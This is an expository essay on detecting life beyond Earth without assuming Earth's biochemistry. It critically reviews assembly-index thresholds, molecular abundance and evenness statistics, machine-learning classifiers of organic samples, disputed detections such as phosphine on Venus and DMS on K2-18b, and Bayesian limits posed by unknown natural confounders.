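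Ewingite's cage contains 24 uranium atoms and 30 carbonate groups, but its symmetry keeps its assembly index low for its size. In the path that Hazen's team describes, 11 joins make three kinds of building block, and five more combine these into two slightly different quarters of the cage. One join then puts a quarter of each kind together to make a half, and the last joins two copies of that half. This path shows only that 18 joins are enough, and a shorter one might exist. The structure itself is also somewhat uncertain, because X-ray measurements could not locate all the carbonate groups. If the cage has the more regular form seen in synthetic versions, the team puts its index at 16.

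The assembly theorists replied that calculating an assembly index is not the same as measuring it. In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) argue that the mineral clusters are highly charged, change easily and combine with other ions in solution in many ways, so a chemist probably could not establish how many identical copies there are. They also say that the threshold applies only to covalently bonded organic molecules. Other kinds of object have different building blocks, so any threshold for them would be different.

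In *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* (2024), Hazen and colleagues answer that the clusters are discrete molecules held together mainly by covalent bonds, and that chemists make them in large numbers and study them in solution. Cronin co-authored two of the four works they cite for this. Crystals of these minerals grow up to a millimetre across, which suggests that the water they grew from held at least a billion copies of the cluster. Hazen and colleagues also say that they did the calculations with the theorists' software and published instructions, and with some coaching by e-mail and video call.

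Hazen's side has the stronger argument about copies, because crystallographers can work out a crystal's structure only if it repeats the same unit many times. It is less certain that the free clusters in the water were all identical, and Walker and colleagues are right that nobody has measured the index of one. But the explanation for the threshold was that undirected chemistry has too many options to keep making the same complex structure. In these minerals, lifeless chemistry apparently does keep making the same complex structure, because some arrangements are much more stable than others.

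Life may have contributed indirectly to some of these minerals, since ewingite and paddlewheelite form in oxidized surroundings and Earth's oxygen comes from photosynthesis. Hazen and colleagues point out that sunlight can also oxidize a lifeless planet as the planet loses hydrogen to space, and that no microbe built the clusters. In their original paper, they say that ilmajokite forms only in igneous or metamorphic rock without any biological influence, but in their reply they accept a description of it as biologically mediated.

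Restricting the threshold to organic molecules avoids false positives from minerals but makes the test less agnostic. In 2021 Marshall's team wrote that the method could reveal living systems whatever elements they were made of, provided they consisted of molecules. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) describes 15 as an empirical value for the water-based organic chemistry studied so far and leaves minerals to future work. Hazen and colleagues conclude that a theory limited to organic molecules cannot be the sole basis of an agnostic biosignature, but they do not reject the theory. The most complex mineral clusters they examined have assembly indices below 25, and some biological molecules have far higher ones, so a higher threshold might still work for minerals.

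### Chemistry that nobody has sampled

*Assembly Spaces* (2026) defines the assembly threshold as a boundary above which objects cannot occur in high copy numbers without life. That is a strong claim about a boundary that chemists found by testing samples. The 2021 list contains nine kinds of lifeless material, counting the meteorite, and none exceeded the threshold. By the formula that Curtis's team used for galaxies with Dyson swarms, those nine results mean, at 95 percent confidence, that up to 28 percent of lifeless materials could exceed it. Even that figure assumes a random sample of all lifeless chemistry, whereas these materials happened to be available on one planet. Lifeless samples are also hard to find on Earth because, as Mathis notes, living things have contaminated nearly everything.

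Assembly theorists can answer that the threshold does not depend on samples alone. *Measuring Molecular Complexity* gives the underlying conjecture that each extra join makes a molecule exponentially less likely to form without life. Marshall's team modeled this with 3 million branching trees, in which each branch stood for a possible reaction. The number of branches grew with each join, and reaction rates varied by a factor of up to 10,000. At an index between 15 and 20, even the most likely molecule made up only about one in 10²³ molecules. The experimental threshold lies at the lower end of that range, and this agreement supports the theory.

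But the result depends heavily on how many outcomes chemistry allows at each step. If each of 20 joins had ten equally likely outcomes, a particular molecule would make up only one part in 10²⁰. If a mineral surface blocked all but two outcomes at each join, the share would be one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the spectrometer proposed for Enceladus would easily detect the molecule even though no organism had made it. Nobody knows whether such a surface exists for organic molecules, but the mineral clusters show that lifeless chemistry can be very selective. Uthamacumaran and colleagues likewise warned that a complex catalytic environment could produce false positives.

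Mathis's best reply is that the critics have not produced a lifeless sample with a high index. This is still a fair challenge, and one confirmed example among organic molecules would weaken the case for the index more than any argument about compression. But it has become harder to say what would count as an example. Cronin and Walker report that experiments in prebiotic chemistry, which tries to recreate the conditions before life, sometimes make molecules with an index above 13. They do not count these molecules as abiotic, because they reserve the word for chemistry without any human influence or design, in which reaction rates have no more than random biases.

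Excluding human design is reasonable, because a chemist who purifies the ingredients and times each step supplies the guidance that the index is meant to detect. But the 2021 paper counted laboratory mixtures as abiotic "besides the chemists that prepared them", and the low scores of those mixtures helped set the threshold. If such mixtures count as lifeless only when they score low, their scores can never contradict the theory.

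The exclusion of non-random biases is a bigger problem for a search on another world. A planet may have minerals, temperature cycles and energy flows that favour the same reactions for millions of years without life. If these produced a high-index molecule in quantity, Cronin and Walker could say that selection had occurred, in their broad sense of the word. This would be consistent with the theory, but we could not infer life from the molecule.

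The threshold may also change with the setting. Cronin and Walker now say that it depends on the kind of object and on the size of the system, because a complex object is more likely to form by chance in a larger system. An ocean that has been reacting for a billion years is a much larger system than a flask. The threshold of 15 also comes from water-based chemistry, so it may not apply to Saturn's moon Titan, the destination of NASA's Dragonfly mission. Titan's surface is far too cold for liquid water, and its thick atmosphere makes complicated organic compounds without life, as far as anyone knows. If Dragonfly found abundant organic molecules with an index of 18, Titan would become the most promising place to look for life beyond Earth, but chemists couldn't rule out a lifeless origin until they learned how complex Titan's chemistry can become without life.

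## Statistical patterns in mixtures of molecules

A mixture of molecules can be evidence of life even if none of the molecules would be on its own. Glycine, the simplest amino acid, forms in spark experiments and occurs in meteorites, so finding it is little evidence of life. Finding it with similar amounts of several heavier amino acids would be stronger evidence, because those are much harder to make without enzymes. In 1965, Lovelock suggested looking for patterns of this kind.

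### Cheap molecules and useful ones

In *Monomer Abundance Distribution Patterns as a Universal Biosignature*, Dorn, Nealson and Adami (2011) developed the idea into a general test. Monomers are small molecules that join to form larger ones, as amino acids form proteins. Without life, the monomers that form most easily are the most common. Amino acids with large side chains are rare in lifeless mixtures because the side chain usually has to form first, which lowers the yield. Large side chains also come in many variants, so each variant is rarer still. Organisms, by contrast, use energy to make the particular molecules they need.

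To test this on amino acids, Dorn's team collected 125 published measurements from soils, sediments and natural waters, and about 30 from meteorites and laboratory syntheses. They compared the amounts of 11 amino acids relative to glycine. Glycine and alanine, the two simplest, dominated the lifeless mixtures. The heavier amino acids used in proteins varied widely in the biological samples but were consistently more abundant there than in the lifeless ones. The main anomaly was a high level of glutamate in the meteorites.

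Cells make membranes from fatty acids, which contain chains of carbon atoms. In sediments, the most common long chain has 16 carbons, and chains with an even number of carbons outnumber those with an odd number. Chains of about 16 carbons make membranes that are stable and flexible in water, which could be true for any water-based life. Even numbers are more common because Earth's organisms lengthen the chains two carbons at a time, but life elsewhere might add one or three.

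### The same test on computer programs

All the biological samples come from a single history of life, so they cannot show whether selection generally produces such patterns. Dorn and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Programs earn extra time by solving logic problems. Each program is a string of instructions from a set of 29, which serve as the monomers. A mutation inserts any of the 29 instructions with equal probability, so without selection all should become equally common.

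The team ran 350 populations for 4,000 generations each, with two very different ancestors, seven mutation rates and 25 repeats of each combination. In nearly all of them, the instruction frequencies settled into a similar uneven pattern. NAND, a logic operation useful for solving the problems, became common, while instructions that often killed the programs became rare. The pattern changed sharply only near the lethal mutation rate, where programs stopped solving problems and shrank.

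In another experiment, the team filled the world with random code, kept the mutation rate too high for anything to survive, and repeatedly added a working program. The instructions stayed equally common until the team lowered the rate and a program spread. When the team raised the rate again, the population died and the pattern disappeared.

This is good evidence that selection can leave a recognizable pattern in a system unrelated to Earth's chemistry. But the researchers knew the baseline because they had written the rules of mutation. Even so, they left out one instruction, which Avida uses to fill empty memory, because they could not estimate its baseline. On another planet, the baseline might be impossible to estimate for almost every molecule. Dorn's team acknowledges that an unfamiliar mineral or temperature could produce odd proportions without life.

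### Evenness without names

Yoffe, Klenner and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular diversity as a biosignature*, borrowed a measure that ecologists use to describe communities of species. If the i-th molecule makes up a share pᵢ of a sample, the diversity of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

At q = 0, D_q is the number of different molecules. Higher values of q give more weight to common molecules. Dividing D_q by the number of different molecules gives the evenness, which is 1 if all the molecules are equally abundant. In a mixture of ten different molecules, with one at 91 percent and the others at 1 percent each, the evenness at q = 2 is 0.12. Yoffe and colleagues calculated evenness over a range of q and compared the resulting curves.

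Amino acids from living things were more even than those from meteorites and laboratory syntheses. Classifying samples by their curves gave scores of about 90 to 100 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Fatty acids from living things were instead less even than the nonbiological ones. Yoffe's team explains that proteins need a broad range of amino acids, while membranes need only a few chain lengths.

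The explanation is sensible but relies on knowing what the molecules are for. For an unfamiliar family of molecules, nobody could predict whether life would make the proportions more or less even. Even for fatty acids, the direction depends on which lifeless samples are used for comparison. Dorn's team found that short chains were more evenly distributed in sediments than in spark experiments, where each longer chain was rarer than the last. Yoffe's team used only lifeless samples with chains of more than six carbons, including products of Fischer–Tropsch synthesis, which builds chains of widely varying lengths from simple gases on a catalyst.

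Age and contamination can also change the proportions. Simple amino acids tend to survive longest, so old biological samples come to resemble lifeless ones. Water from volcanic vents at 350 °C or more, some dinosaur eggshell and chert more than three billion years old all fell between the biological and lifeless groups. The Nakhla meteorite is heavily contaminated with material from Earth, and it fell among the biological samples because the method correctly detected life that had entered it after it landed.

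Yoffe and colleagues also simulated radiation damage to amino acids in the top 50 millimetres of ice on Jupiter's moon Europa. The biological mixture resembled a lifeless one only briefly, before too little of it was left to classify. This result is encouraging for a mission to Europa, although the simulation covered only one kind of damage.

### Training a classifier on fragments

Researchers can let a computer find whatever separates known biological samples from lifeless ones, instead of choosing a statistic in advance. Guttenberg, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied machine learning to this problem in *Classification of the Biogenicity of Complex Organic Mixtures*. Cleaves, Hystad and colleagues (2023), in *A robust, agnostic molecular biosignature based on machine learning*, later tried it on samples broken up by heat, a process called pyrolysis. The fragments pass through a long, narrow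 column, which some cross faster than others, and a mass spectrometer weighs them as they emerge. This produces a set of peaks plotted by time and mass. An algorithm then looks for features of the peaks that distinguish the two kinds of sample.

The samples included living cells, fossil material, meteorites and laboratory mixtures. According to the team's conference abstract, *A Robust Molecular Biosignature Based on Machine Learning* (2023), coal and petroleum followed a different trend from living cells. The model was about 90 percent accurate, but that figure does not show how many of its errors were missed life and how many were false alarms, which matters a great deal for a search on another world.

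A larger study from an overlapping team, *Organic geochemical evidence for life in Archean rocks* (Wong, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), reports both kinds of error. The researchers analysed 406 samples using a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts a sample by a series of yes-or-no questions about its peaks. The sample's biogenic probability is the share of trees that classify it as biological.

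The table compares three versions of the model. All three used the same 77 lifeless samples, 42 of them meteorites and 35 synthetic. The errors cover both the training and test samples. The accuracies come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

| Biological samples used | Number | Biological samples missed | Lifeless samples labelled biological | Cross-validated accuracy |
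|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern plants and animals | 97 | 2 | 1 | 98.3% |
| Ancient material, including coal and fossil wood | 87 | 4 | 8 | 92.7% |
| Ancient rocks without coal or fossil wood | 89 | 0 | 18 | 91.6% |

The second and third versions have similar accuracies but make very different errors. A modest change in the biological examples more than doubled the false alarms among the same lifeless samples. The third version's false alarms included polystyrene and Tissint, a Martian meteorite. When Wong's team applied this version to 42 ancient rocks of unknown origin, it classified every one as biological. That is weak evidence that the rocks are biological, because it had also misclassified 23 percent of the lifeless samples.

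Wong and colleagues therefore accept a rock as probably biological only if both versions trained on ancient material give it a probability of at least 0.60. No lifeless sample passed, but 11 rock samples did, including two pieces of South African chert 3.33 billion years old. Previously, clear records of complex biological molecules went back only about 1.6 billion years. However, the 77 lifeless samples had also helped to train the models. Even if they had been a fresh random sample, no false alarms among 77 would still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 3.8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

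The third study, *Discriminating abiotic and biotic organics in meteorite and terrestrial samples* (Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues, 2025), used gentler chemistry and far fewer samples. The researchers used a solvent to extract organic compounds from eight meteorites and ten samples of soil, shale and coal, separated the compounds in two successive columns, and measured the masses of their fragments. Their software, LifeTracer, recorded which of 9,152 features each sample contained and fitted a formula that weights each feature by how well it predicts the sample's origin.

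Saeedi's team tested the formula on two samples at a time after fitting it to the other 16. Its accuracy was just over 87 percent, or about two errors in 18. The strongest sign of a meteorite was naphthalene, a compound of two fused carbon rings, which LifeTracer identified in seven of the eight meteorites. Many of the features were instrument noise or contamination, but ignoring those the team identified did not change the accuracy.

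The greater problem with LifeTracer is that every lifeless sample came from space and every biological one from Earth, so the formula may be distinguishing meteorites from soil, which differ in many ways besides life. The team included soil from where the Murchison meteorite fell, which is a useful check for local contamination. But to separate the effect of life from the effect of being on Earth, they would need lifeless soil from Earth, where there is hardly any.

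### How agnostic are the classifiers?

Cleaves and colleagues argue that their method suits alien biology because it does not need to identify any compound. But a model can depend on a compound without identifying it. A molecule's fragments appear at particular times and masses, and a model trained on those positions may only recognize the usual fragments of Earth's proteins, fats and plant fibres. A follow-up abstract, *Detection of Agnostic Molecular Biosignatures in Pyrolysis Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry Data* (2024), reports that the features that separate the classes are common in biological samples and rare in lifeless ones. If so, life made of other molecules might lack those features and be classified as lifeless.

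If every amino acid in a sample were replaced with a different, unknown molecule in the same proportions, the evenness curve would not change. The landscape of peaks would change completely, and there would be no reason to trust a classifier trained on the old one. Evenness is more agnostic in this respect, although somebody still has to decide which molecules belong to the same family. The models that Rutter and colleagues train on spectra also depend on familiar molecules, but they predict an assembly index, which is defined for any molecule, whereas "biological" has no such definition here, only examples from one planet.

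Wong's team inadvertently showed how narrow that training can be. The most accurate version, trained on modern plants and animals, classified 34 of 49 samples of coal, fossil wood and similar material as lifeless. All the samples were remains of organisms from Earth, altered by heat and time. Alien life could differ chemically from modern life on Earth far more than coal does.

Training on fossils helps, but the classifier still labels older rocks as biological less often. The version that included coal classified 93 percent of rocks from the last 541 million years as biological, but only 47 percent of those older than 2.5 billion years. Either the oldest rocks have lost their biological pattern or more of their organic matter was never biological, and the classifier's results don't show which. The training labels also depend on other evidence, because geologists had judged many of the ancient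 rocks to be biological from their setting and carbon isotopes.

Wong and colleagues point out that contamination is less of a problem if it affects both classes equally, and they are testing this by adding known contaminants. But a contaminant can also change the result for a single sample. A model trained to recognize photosynthesis gave the outside of a sea squirt a 0.71 probability of being photosynthetic and the inside only 0.33. The team later learned that algae often grow on sea squirts.

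*Developing An AI Method Of Identifying Life On Other Worlds* mentions that Viking and the Curiosity rover both carried pyrolysis instruments. But if perchlorate in the Martian soil destroys organic matter during heating, as Benner argues, the fragments from Mars may not match training data from samples without perchlorate.

### A fair test on unfamiliar chemistry

All these studies split their data at random, which tests whether a model can recognize more samples like those it was trained on. A fairer test would use whole kinds of sample that were left out of training, such as all the plants or all the fossils. Researchers should do the same with lifeless chemistry, for example by leaving out every meteorite or every product of one reaction. Both classes should also include samples with similar histories of heating, radiation and laboratory preparation, so that the model cannot use differences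 in those histories to tell the classes apart.

Even this would test only Earth's biochemistry. Researchers could go further with Avida, where they can change the instruction set and know for certain which worlds contain replicators. They could train a classifier on several such worlds, then test it on one with instructions it had never encountered. If it failed, there would be strong reason to doubt that it had learned anything general about selection, though success would not prove that it works on molecules.

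The model should also allow for samples that resemble neither class. A random forest with two labels has to divide its votes between them, however strange the sample. Dorn's team proposed modeling only lifeless chemistry and flagging whatever departs from it. This doesn't require an example of alien life, which nobody can yet supply, but it does require a thorough survey of what lifeless chemistry can produce. Wong and colleagues also want a more diverse set of lifeless samples. Many remain untested, and chemists can readily make new ones.

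## How much evidence a detection gives when natural causes are unknown

A survey of lifeless chemistry covers only the processes that people have thought to test, and every method described so far has a similar gap. Four claims from the past 120 years show how much this gap can matter.

### Canals, a radio signal and a gas on Venus

In 1906 the *New York Times* announced on its front page that there was life on Mars. The astronomer Percival Lowell had seen long straight lines on the planet and taken them for canals. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (Kipping, 2026) attributes the lines to the way human vision joins faint, separate details into patterns. Researchers were only beginning to understand this effect, although Evans and Maunder had published on it in 1903.

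In 1977 a radio telescope in Ohio detected the Wow! signal, a strong narrow-band signal near the hydrogen line at 1,420 megahertz, where Cocconi and Morrison had suggested listening. Nobody has detected it again. Technology was the only known source of such narrow signals at that frequency. In 2024 Méndez and colleagues proposed that cold hydrogen clouds could also produce them by stimulated emission, the process behind lasers. The proposal may be wrong, but astronomers can no longer assume that such signals have no natural source. The discovery of pulsars had already ruled out the same assumption about regular radio pulses.

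Phosphine, a gas of phosphorus and hydrogen, was considered an especially good biosignature. Some microbes on Earth make it in places without oxygen, and in 2020 Clara Sousa-Silva and colleagues wrote that it had "no known abiotic false positives on terrestrial planets". That September, a team led by Jane Greaves of Cardiff University reported 20 parts per billion of it on Venus. According to TRT World's *Life on Venus?*, the planet's acidic clouds destroy phosphine quickly, so something had to be replacing it. The team considered volcanoes, meteorites, lightning and chemical reactions, and found none sufficient to explain it. Sousa-Silva, a co-author, called life the most plausible explanation.

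Researchers first questioned the measurement. Superinteressante's *Vida em Vênus?* reports that independent teams reanalysed the data and found far less phosphine, or no proof of any. Greaves's team acknowledged a calibration error in the data from ALMA, the more powerful of the two telescopes it used, and lowered its average phosphine estimate to about 1 part per billion. Other astronomers argued that the signal might come from sulfur dioxide, which is common on Venus.

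Scientists have also proposed ways phosphine could form without life. In 2021 Truong and Lunine suggested that volcanoes bring up phosphides from the mantle, which react with sulfuric acid. In Superinteressante's *Estudo sugere que fosfina encontrada em Vênus é resultado de erupções vulcânicas*, Janusz Petkowski, who took part in the original discovery, doubts that Venus has enough volcanism and points out that nobody knows whether its mantle contains phosphides. Kipping cites two more proposed routes, from 2022 and 2024, which start from phosphorus compounds that contain oxygen.

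The claimed detection of phosphine on Venus remains unresolved. *The science case for an in-situ measurement platform in the Venus clouds* (2026) calls it "disputed", and *Probing Exoplanetary Chemistry with Ariel* (2026) calls it "highly controversial". *JCMT–Venus* (2026) describes monitoring campaigns that use the telescope that first picked up phosphine's weak signal and are designed to be sensitive to it. The campaigns also track sulfur dioxide from day to day, which may help to distinguish the two gases.

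### Dimethyl sulfide on K2-18b

The planet K2-18b is 124 light-years away and has about 8.6 times the Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius. In 2023 a group led by Nikku Madhusudhan found methane, carbon dioxide and a hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS) in its near-infrared spectrum from JWST. On Earth, DMS comes overwhelmingly from marine life. In 2025 the group reported DMS, or the related dimethyl disulfide, in a mid-infrared spectrum with a significance of about 3σ. The data were about 20 times as likely under a model that included these gases as under one that did not.

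That factor of 20 compares only two models of a spectrum, so it doesn't measure the evidence for life over no life or account for models that the group left out. Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated* reports that Luis Welbanks of Arizona State University and his colleagues tried more than 90 other models, most of which contained some hydrocarbon. Almost all fitted the spectrum at least as well as DMS did. Among the better fits was propyne, which can form without life.

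Other researchers doubt that the spectrum shows any unusual molecule. *The atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2026) notes that the mid-infrared data are less certain than the data at shorter wavelengths. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) combines climate and photochemistry models and finds that they support an ordinary sub-Neptune (a planet somewhat smaller than Neptune) without DMS. It also finds no strong evidence for a water-rich interior, although Madhusudhan's group has proposed that K2-18b has an ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere. Even a secure detection of DMS would leave its source uncertain, because chemists have suggested ways to make it without life. Vidal and colleagues add that a follow-up search for technological signals at two sites found no good candidates.

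The Cambridge group has since produced a better argument that the feature is real. In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) analysed the mid-infrared spectra of ten planets in the same way, searching each for more than 150 trace gases. A fault in the instrument should produce similar features in every planet's spectrum, while random noise should not be correlated between planets. The team found hints of complex molecules in K2-18b and two other temperate sub-Neptunes, but not in the seven planets that are too hot or too large for life. They conclude that molecules probably cause the features, but that more observations are needed to identify the molecules and determine whether life is involved.

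This comparison checks the instrument reasonably well but the chemistry poorly, because the three planets are similar and may share some lifeless process that the hotter planets lack. Earlier analyses also favoured different molecules on different planets, such as isobutene and 1-pentene on TOI-732 c. A 2026 search through more than 650 molecules still found that DMS was the most likely if the feature on K2-18b is real, but *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes the statistical evidence for it as "highly disputed".

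### Bayes' rule for life against a confounder

Bayes' rule describes how a detection should change the odds of life:

P(life | sign) / P(no life | sign) = [P(life) / P(no life)] × [P(sign | life) / P(sign | no life)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the detection. The second is the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Doubts Grow About the Biosignature Approach to Alien Hunting* (2024) explains that an astronomer therefore needs three probabilities: that life arose on the planet, that life there would produce the sign, and that a lifeless planet would produce it.

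Suppose that 1 percent of planets have life, and that the sign appears on 80 percent of planets with life and 8 percent of planets without it. The Bayes factor is 10, and a planet with the sign has about a 9 percent chance of having life. If the sign appeared on only 0.8 percent of lifeless planets, the chance would be about 50 percent.

The third probability is the sum of two parts:

P(sign | no life) = P(sign from known causes) + P(sign from unknown causes).

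Chemists can calculate the probability that known natural causes would produce the signal, and sometimes show that it is tiny, as Greaves's team did when it dismissed volcanoes and lightning. But the total for all natural causes can't be smaller than the probability that unknown ones would produce the signal, which nobody knows how to calculate.

Proving life by elimination has another weakness, which Kipping and the astronomer Jason Wright describe in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023). In its broadest form, the alien hypothesis can fit any data, because aliens might do anything. It therefore looks like the better explanation whenever the natural one seems to fail, as it will for a few outliers in any large sample. Applying Bayes' rule consistently offers some protection, because a hypothesis that allows every possible observation has to divide its probability among them and can't give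 a high probability to each.

### Kipping's calculation

Kipping asks what a survey could establish if astronomers admitted complete ignorance about confounders. He assumes a perfect detector that never misses the sign or reports one that isn't there. Each target has a life-made sign with probability f and one from a confounder with probability C. It tests negative only if it has neither, so the chance of a positive is

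p = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − C).

He compares the hypothesis that f = 0 with the hypothesis that f is above 0, and calls a Bayes factor of 10 strong evidence. The simplest version uses a diffuse (spread-out) prior, in this case one that makes every value of f and C between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The best possible case for life is that all N targets test positive. The Bayes factor then takes three steps to work out:

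1. Without life, the chance of N positives is Cᴺ. Its average over all values of C is 1/(N + 1).
2. With life, fix C for the moment. As f runs from 0 to 1, p runs evenly from C to 1, so the average of pᴺ is (1 + C + C² + … + Cᴺ)/(N + 1).
3. Averaging over C replaces each Cᵏ with 1/(k + 1), which gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1))/(N + 1).

Dividing the third result by the first leaves

Bayes factor for life = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

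This sum is the harmonic number H(N + 1), as in Kipping's own formula, and it grows extremely slowly.

| Targets, all positive | Bayes factor for life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 12,366 | 10.0 |

The planned Habitable Worlds Observatory might examine about 25 planets. Under these priors, it could find the sign on all of them without providing strong evidence of life. A confounder rate near 1 would explain that result as well as a life rate near 1 would, and the two are equally plausible under the priors.

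Two other diffuse priors give even larger numbers. With the Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1, Kipping estimates that a survey would need 4.4 × 10¹³ targets, all positive. With a prior that makes every number of positives equally likely, he estimates 6.7 × 10¹³. His formulas keep only the fastest-growing term. For the Jeffreys prior, including the constants he drops lowers the requirement to about 4 × 10¹¹ targets, still far beyond any planned survey of planets.

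The uniform prior on f makes common life much more likely than rare life, so evidence against common life can look like evidence against any life. If n of N targets test positive, the Bayes factor for life is H(N + 1) − H(N − n). Fifteen positives among 25 planets would give 0.93, which counts slightly against life. Nine targets with no positives would favour "no life" by a factor of 10, even though nine planets would all lack the sign 91 percent of the time if 1 percent of planets had it.

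Kipping applies the formula to Project Hephaistos, where about 11,000 of 320,000 sources had the colours of a possible Dyson sphere. This gives a factor of about 29 in favour of confounders alone, and he notes that the team reached the same view by other means. The factor is good evidence that Dyson spheres are not common, but it is very little evidence about whether a few of the 320,000 sources were Dyson spheres.

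### Two groups with the same confounders

Medical researchers deal with an unknown false-positive rate by testing people known not to have the disease. Astronomers have no set of planets known to be lifeless but otherwise like the ones they want to test. Kipping proposes dividing the targets into two groups, A and B, that have different rates of life but the same confounder rate. Neither group has to be lifeless. Since

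p_A − p_B = (f_A − f_B)(1 − C),

a real difference between the groups' rates of positives can't come from the confounder alone.

With 12 planets in each group, there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible results. Kipping finds that 40 of them, or 24 percent, would be strong evidence of life, and 21 would be strong evidence against it. If all 12 planets in one group tested positive and none in the other did, the Bayes factor would exceed 33,000. A survey in which all 24 planets tested positive would have twice as many positives but be far less informative, because the groups would not differ. With 76 planets in total, more than half of the possible results would be strong evidence of life.

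These are shares of the possible results, not chances of success. In the 24-planet survey, strong evidence requires a gap of about seven positives between the groups, and even seven against none gives a factor of only 5.4. For the expected gap to be seven, f_A and f_B would have to differ by 58 percentage points with no confounders, or by 83 with a confounder rate of 30 percent. If life is rare in both groups, the survey will almost certainly be inconclusive.

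Kipping concedes that suitable groups are also hard to find. A property that makes life more likely will often change a planet's chemistry too. For example, planets outside the habitable zone are unlikely to have liquid water on their surfaces, but they would also have different confounders from planets inside it, and some might be inhabited anyway.

He tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that share it. If life can spread between neighbours, it should be more common in the second group, and he sees no obvious reason for confounders to differ between the groups. But nobody knows how many stars near enough to study have two planets in the habitable zone, or exactly where habitable zones end. Having a neighbour also seems unlikely to raise the rate of life by anything like 58 points.

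Searching one group for two different biosignatures would not solve the problem, because an unknown process might produce both.

### Better signs and stricter standards

*False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis* (Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues, 2022) concludes that high confidence in a detection requires either a strong prior expectation of life or a sign without false positives. Kipping rejects the first option because people who strongly expect life will tend to find it, so a survey would teach them little. This objection is fair for an unsupported prior, but it would not apply to a strong prior based on evidence, such as experiments showing that life starts easily.

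Foote and colleagues prefer the second option and want signs based on a theory of what life is, tested in experiments on its origin. The assembly index is an attempt at this, and its history shows how hard it is to be sure that lifeless chemistry can't produce a sign. Kipping thinks some technosignatures come closest to having no plausible confounder, and gives the example of a laser that pulses out 100 places of π. But most living worlds would never produce such a signature.

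Astrobiologists have also tried to set standards for announcing a discovery. In 2021 a NASA-affiliated group proposed the seven-level Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale.

| Level | What researchers must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a signal known to result from life |
| 2 | Rule out contamination |
| 3 | Show or predict that life could produce the signal in that environment |
| 4 | Show that all known nonliving sources are implausible there |
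| 5 | Detect another, independent sign of life |
| 6 | Rule out alternatives that others propose after the announcement |
| 7 | Independently observe biological behaviour predicted for that environment |

Level 4 is the weak point because it rules out only the known sources, not what philosophers of science call "unconceived alternatives", the explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Durham University's *How to prove you've discovered alien life* (2023) argues that ruling out the known sources means little until scientists have explored a good part of the possible ones, and for most biosignatures they haven't. Greaves's team could have claimed level 4 for phosphine in 2020, before chemists had suggested most of the routes now under discussion.

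*Life on the Edge* (2025) restates the levels as probabilities. Its version of level 4 requires the probability of getting the signal without life to be below a fixed threshold. This is stricter than the original wording because it includes unknown causes, but researchers would still have to estimate how likely those are. Level 6 is more practical because it gives critics time to think of alternatives, although it can't show when none are left.

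A workshop of 125 scientists in July 2021 produced a different framework. Meadows, Graham and colleagues (2022) present it in *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* as five questions: whether the signal is authentic, whether researchers have identified it correctly, whether a nonliving source could produce it, whether life would be likely to produce it in that environment, and whether there is independent evidence either way. They advise being fairly certain about the first two before putting much effort into the rest. Neither the Venus claim nor the K2-18b claim has reached that point, because scientists still disagree about whether the gas is there. Kipping's model assumes a perfect detector, which leaves out such disputes, so real surveys face a harder task than the one he models.

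Meadows and colleagues also insist that researchers test life as a hypothesis in its own right. Sousa-Silva took the more traditional view in 2020 that life should always be the last resort. Following that view means estimating only half of the Bayes factor, how likely the signal would be without life, and neglecting how likely it would be with life. If organisms in the clouds of Venus would be unlikely to make phosphine, then phosphine is poor evidence for them even when no other source is known.

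### Are diffuse priors too pessimistic?

Kipping defends uniform priors by pointing out how much a small assumption can change the result. If astronomers could be sure that C was at most 0.9, they would need only 14 positives out of 14 for strong evidence, instead of 12,366 out of 12,366. With a limit of 0.999 they would need 461, and with 0.9999, 2,165. He doubts anyone could justify choosing one of the last two limits over the other.

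The same sensitivity is also an argument against his conclusion, because it means that very modest knowledge would help a great deal. Suppose astronomers knew of one lifeless planet, typical of the planets in the survey, that did not have the sign. Under Kipping's uniform prior, that observation makes high confounder rates less likely, and the Bayes factor for life becomes

(n + 1) / (N − n + 1).

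Nine positives out of nine would then be enough. Kipping does not give the figures below, but they follow from his model.

| Typical lifeless planets known to lack the sign | Targets needed, if all are positive | Positives needed among 25 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,366 | Not possible |
| 1 | 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 |

Complete ignorance about confounders is therefore an extreme assumption. A uniform prior on the rate at which lifeless planets show the sign gives each one a 50 percent chance of showing it, and treats a rate above 99 percent as being as likely as one below 1 percent. Few chemists would accept that prior for a gas that sunlight destroys within years and that no known rock produces in quantity.

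Kipping could reply that the comparison planets have to be typical, and that we don't know enough to judge whether they are. This is a strong reply for K2-18b. We can learn almost nothing from Mars and Venus about lifeless chemistry under a thick hydrogen atmosphere, and the seven other planets in Binet's survey are too hot or too large to be fair controls. For oxygen and methane on a rocky planet with an ocean, scientists have better models and more relevant measurements, so a uniform prior seems much too pessimistic. Kipping's own remedy requires a similar judgement, since somebody has to decide that two groups of planets share a confounder rate.

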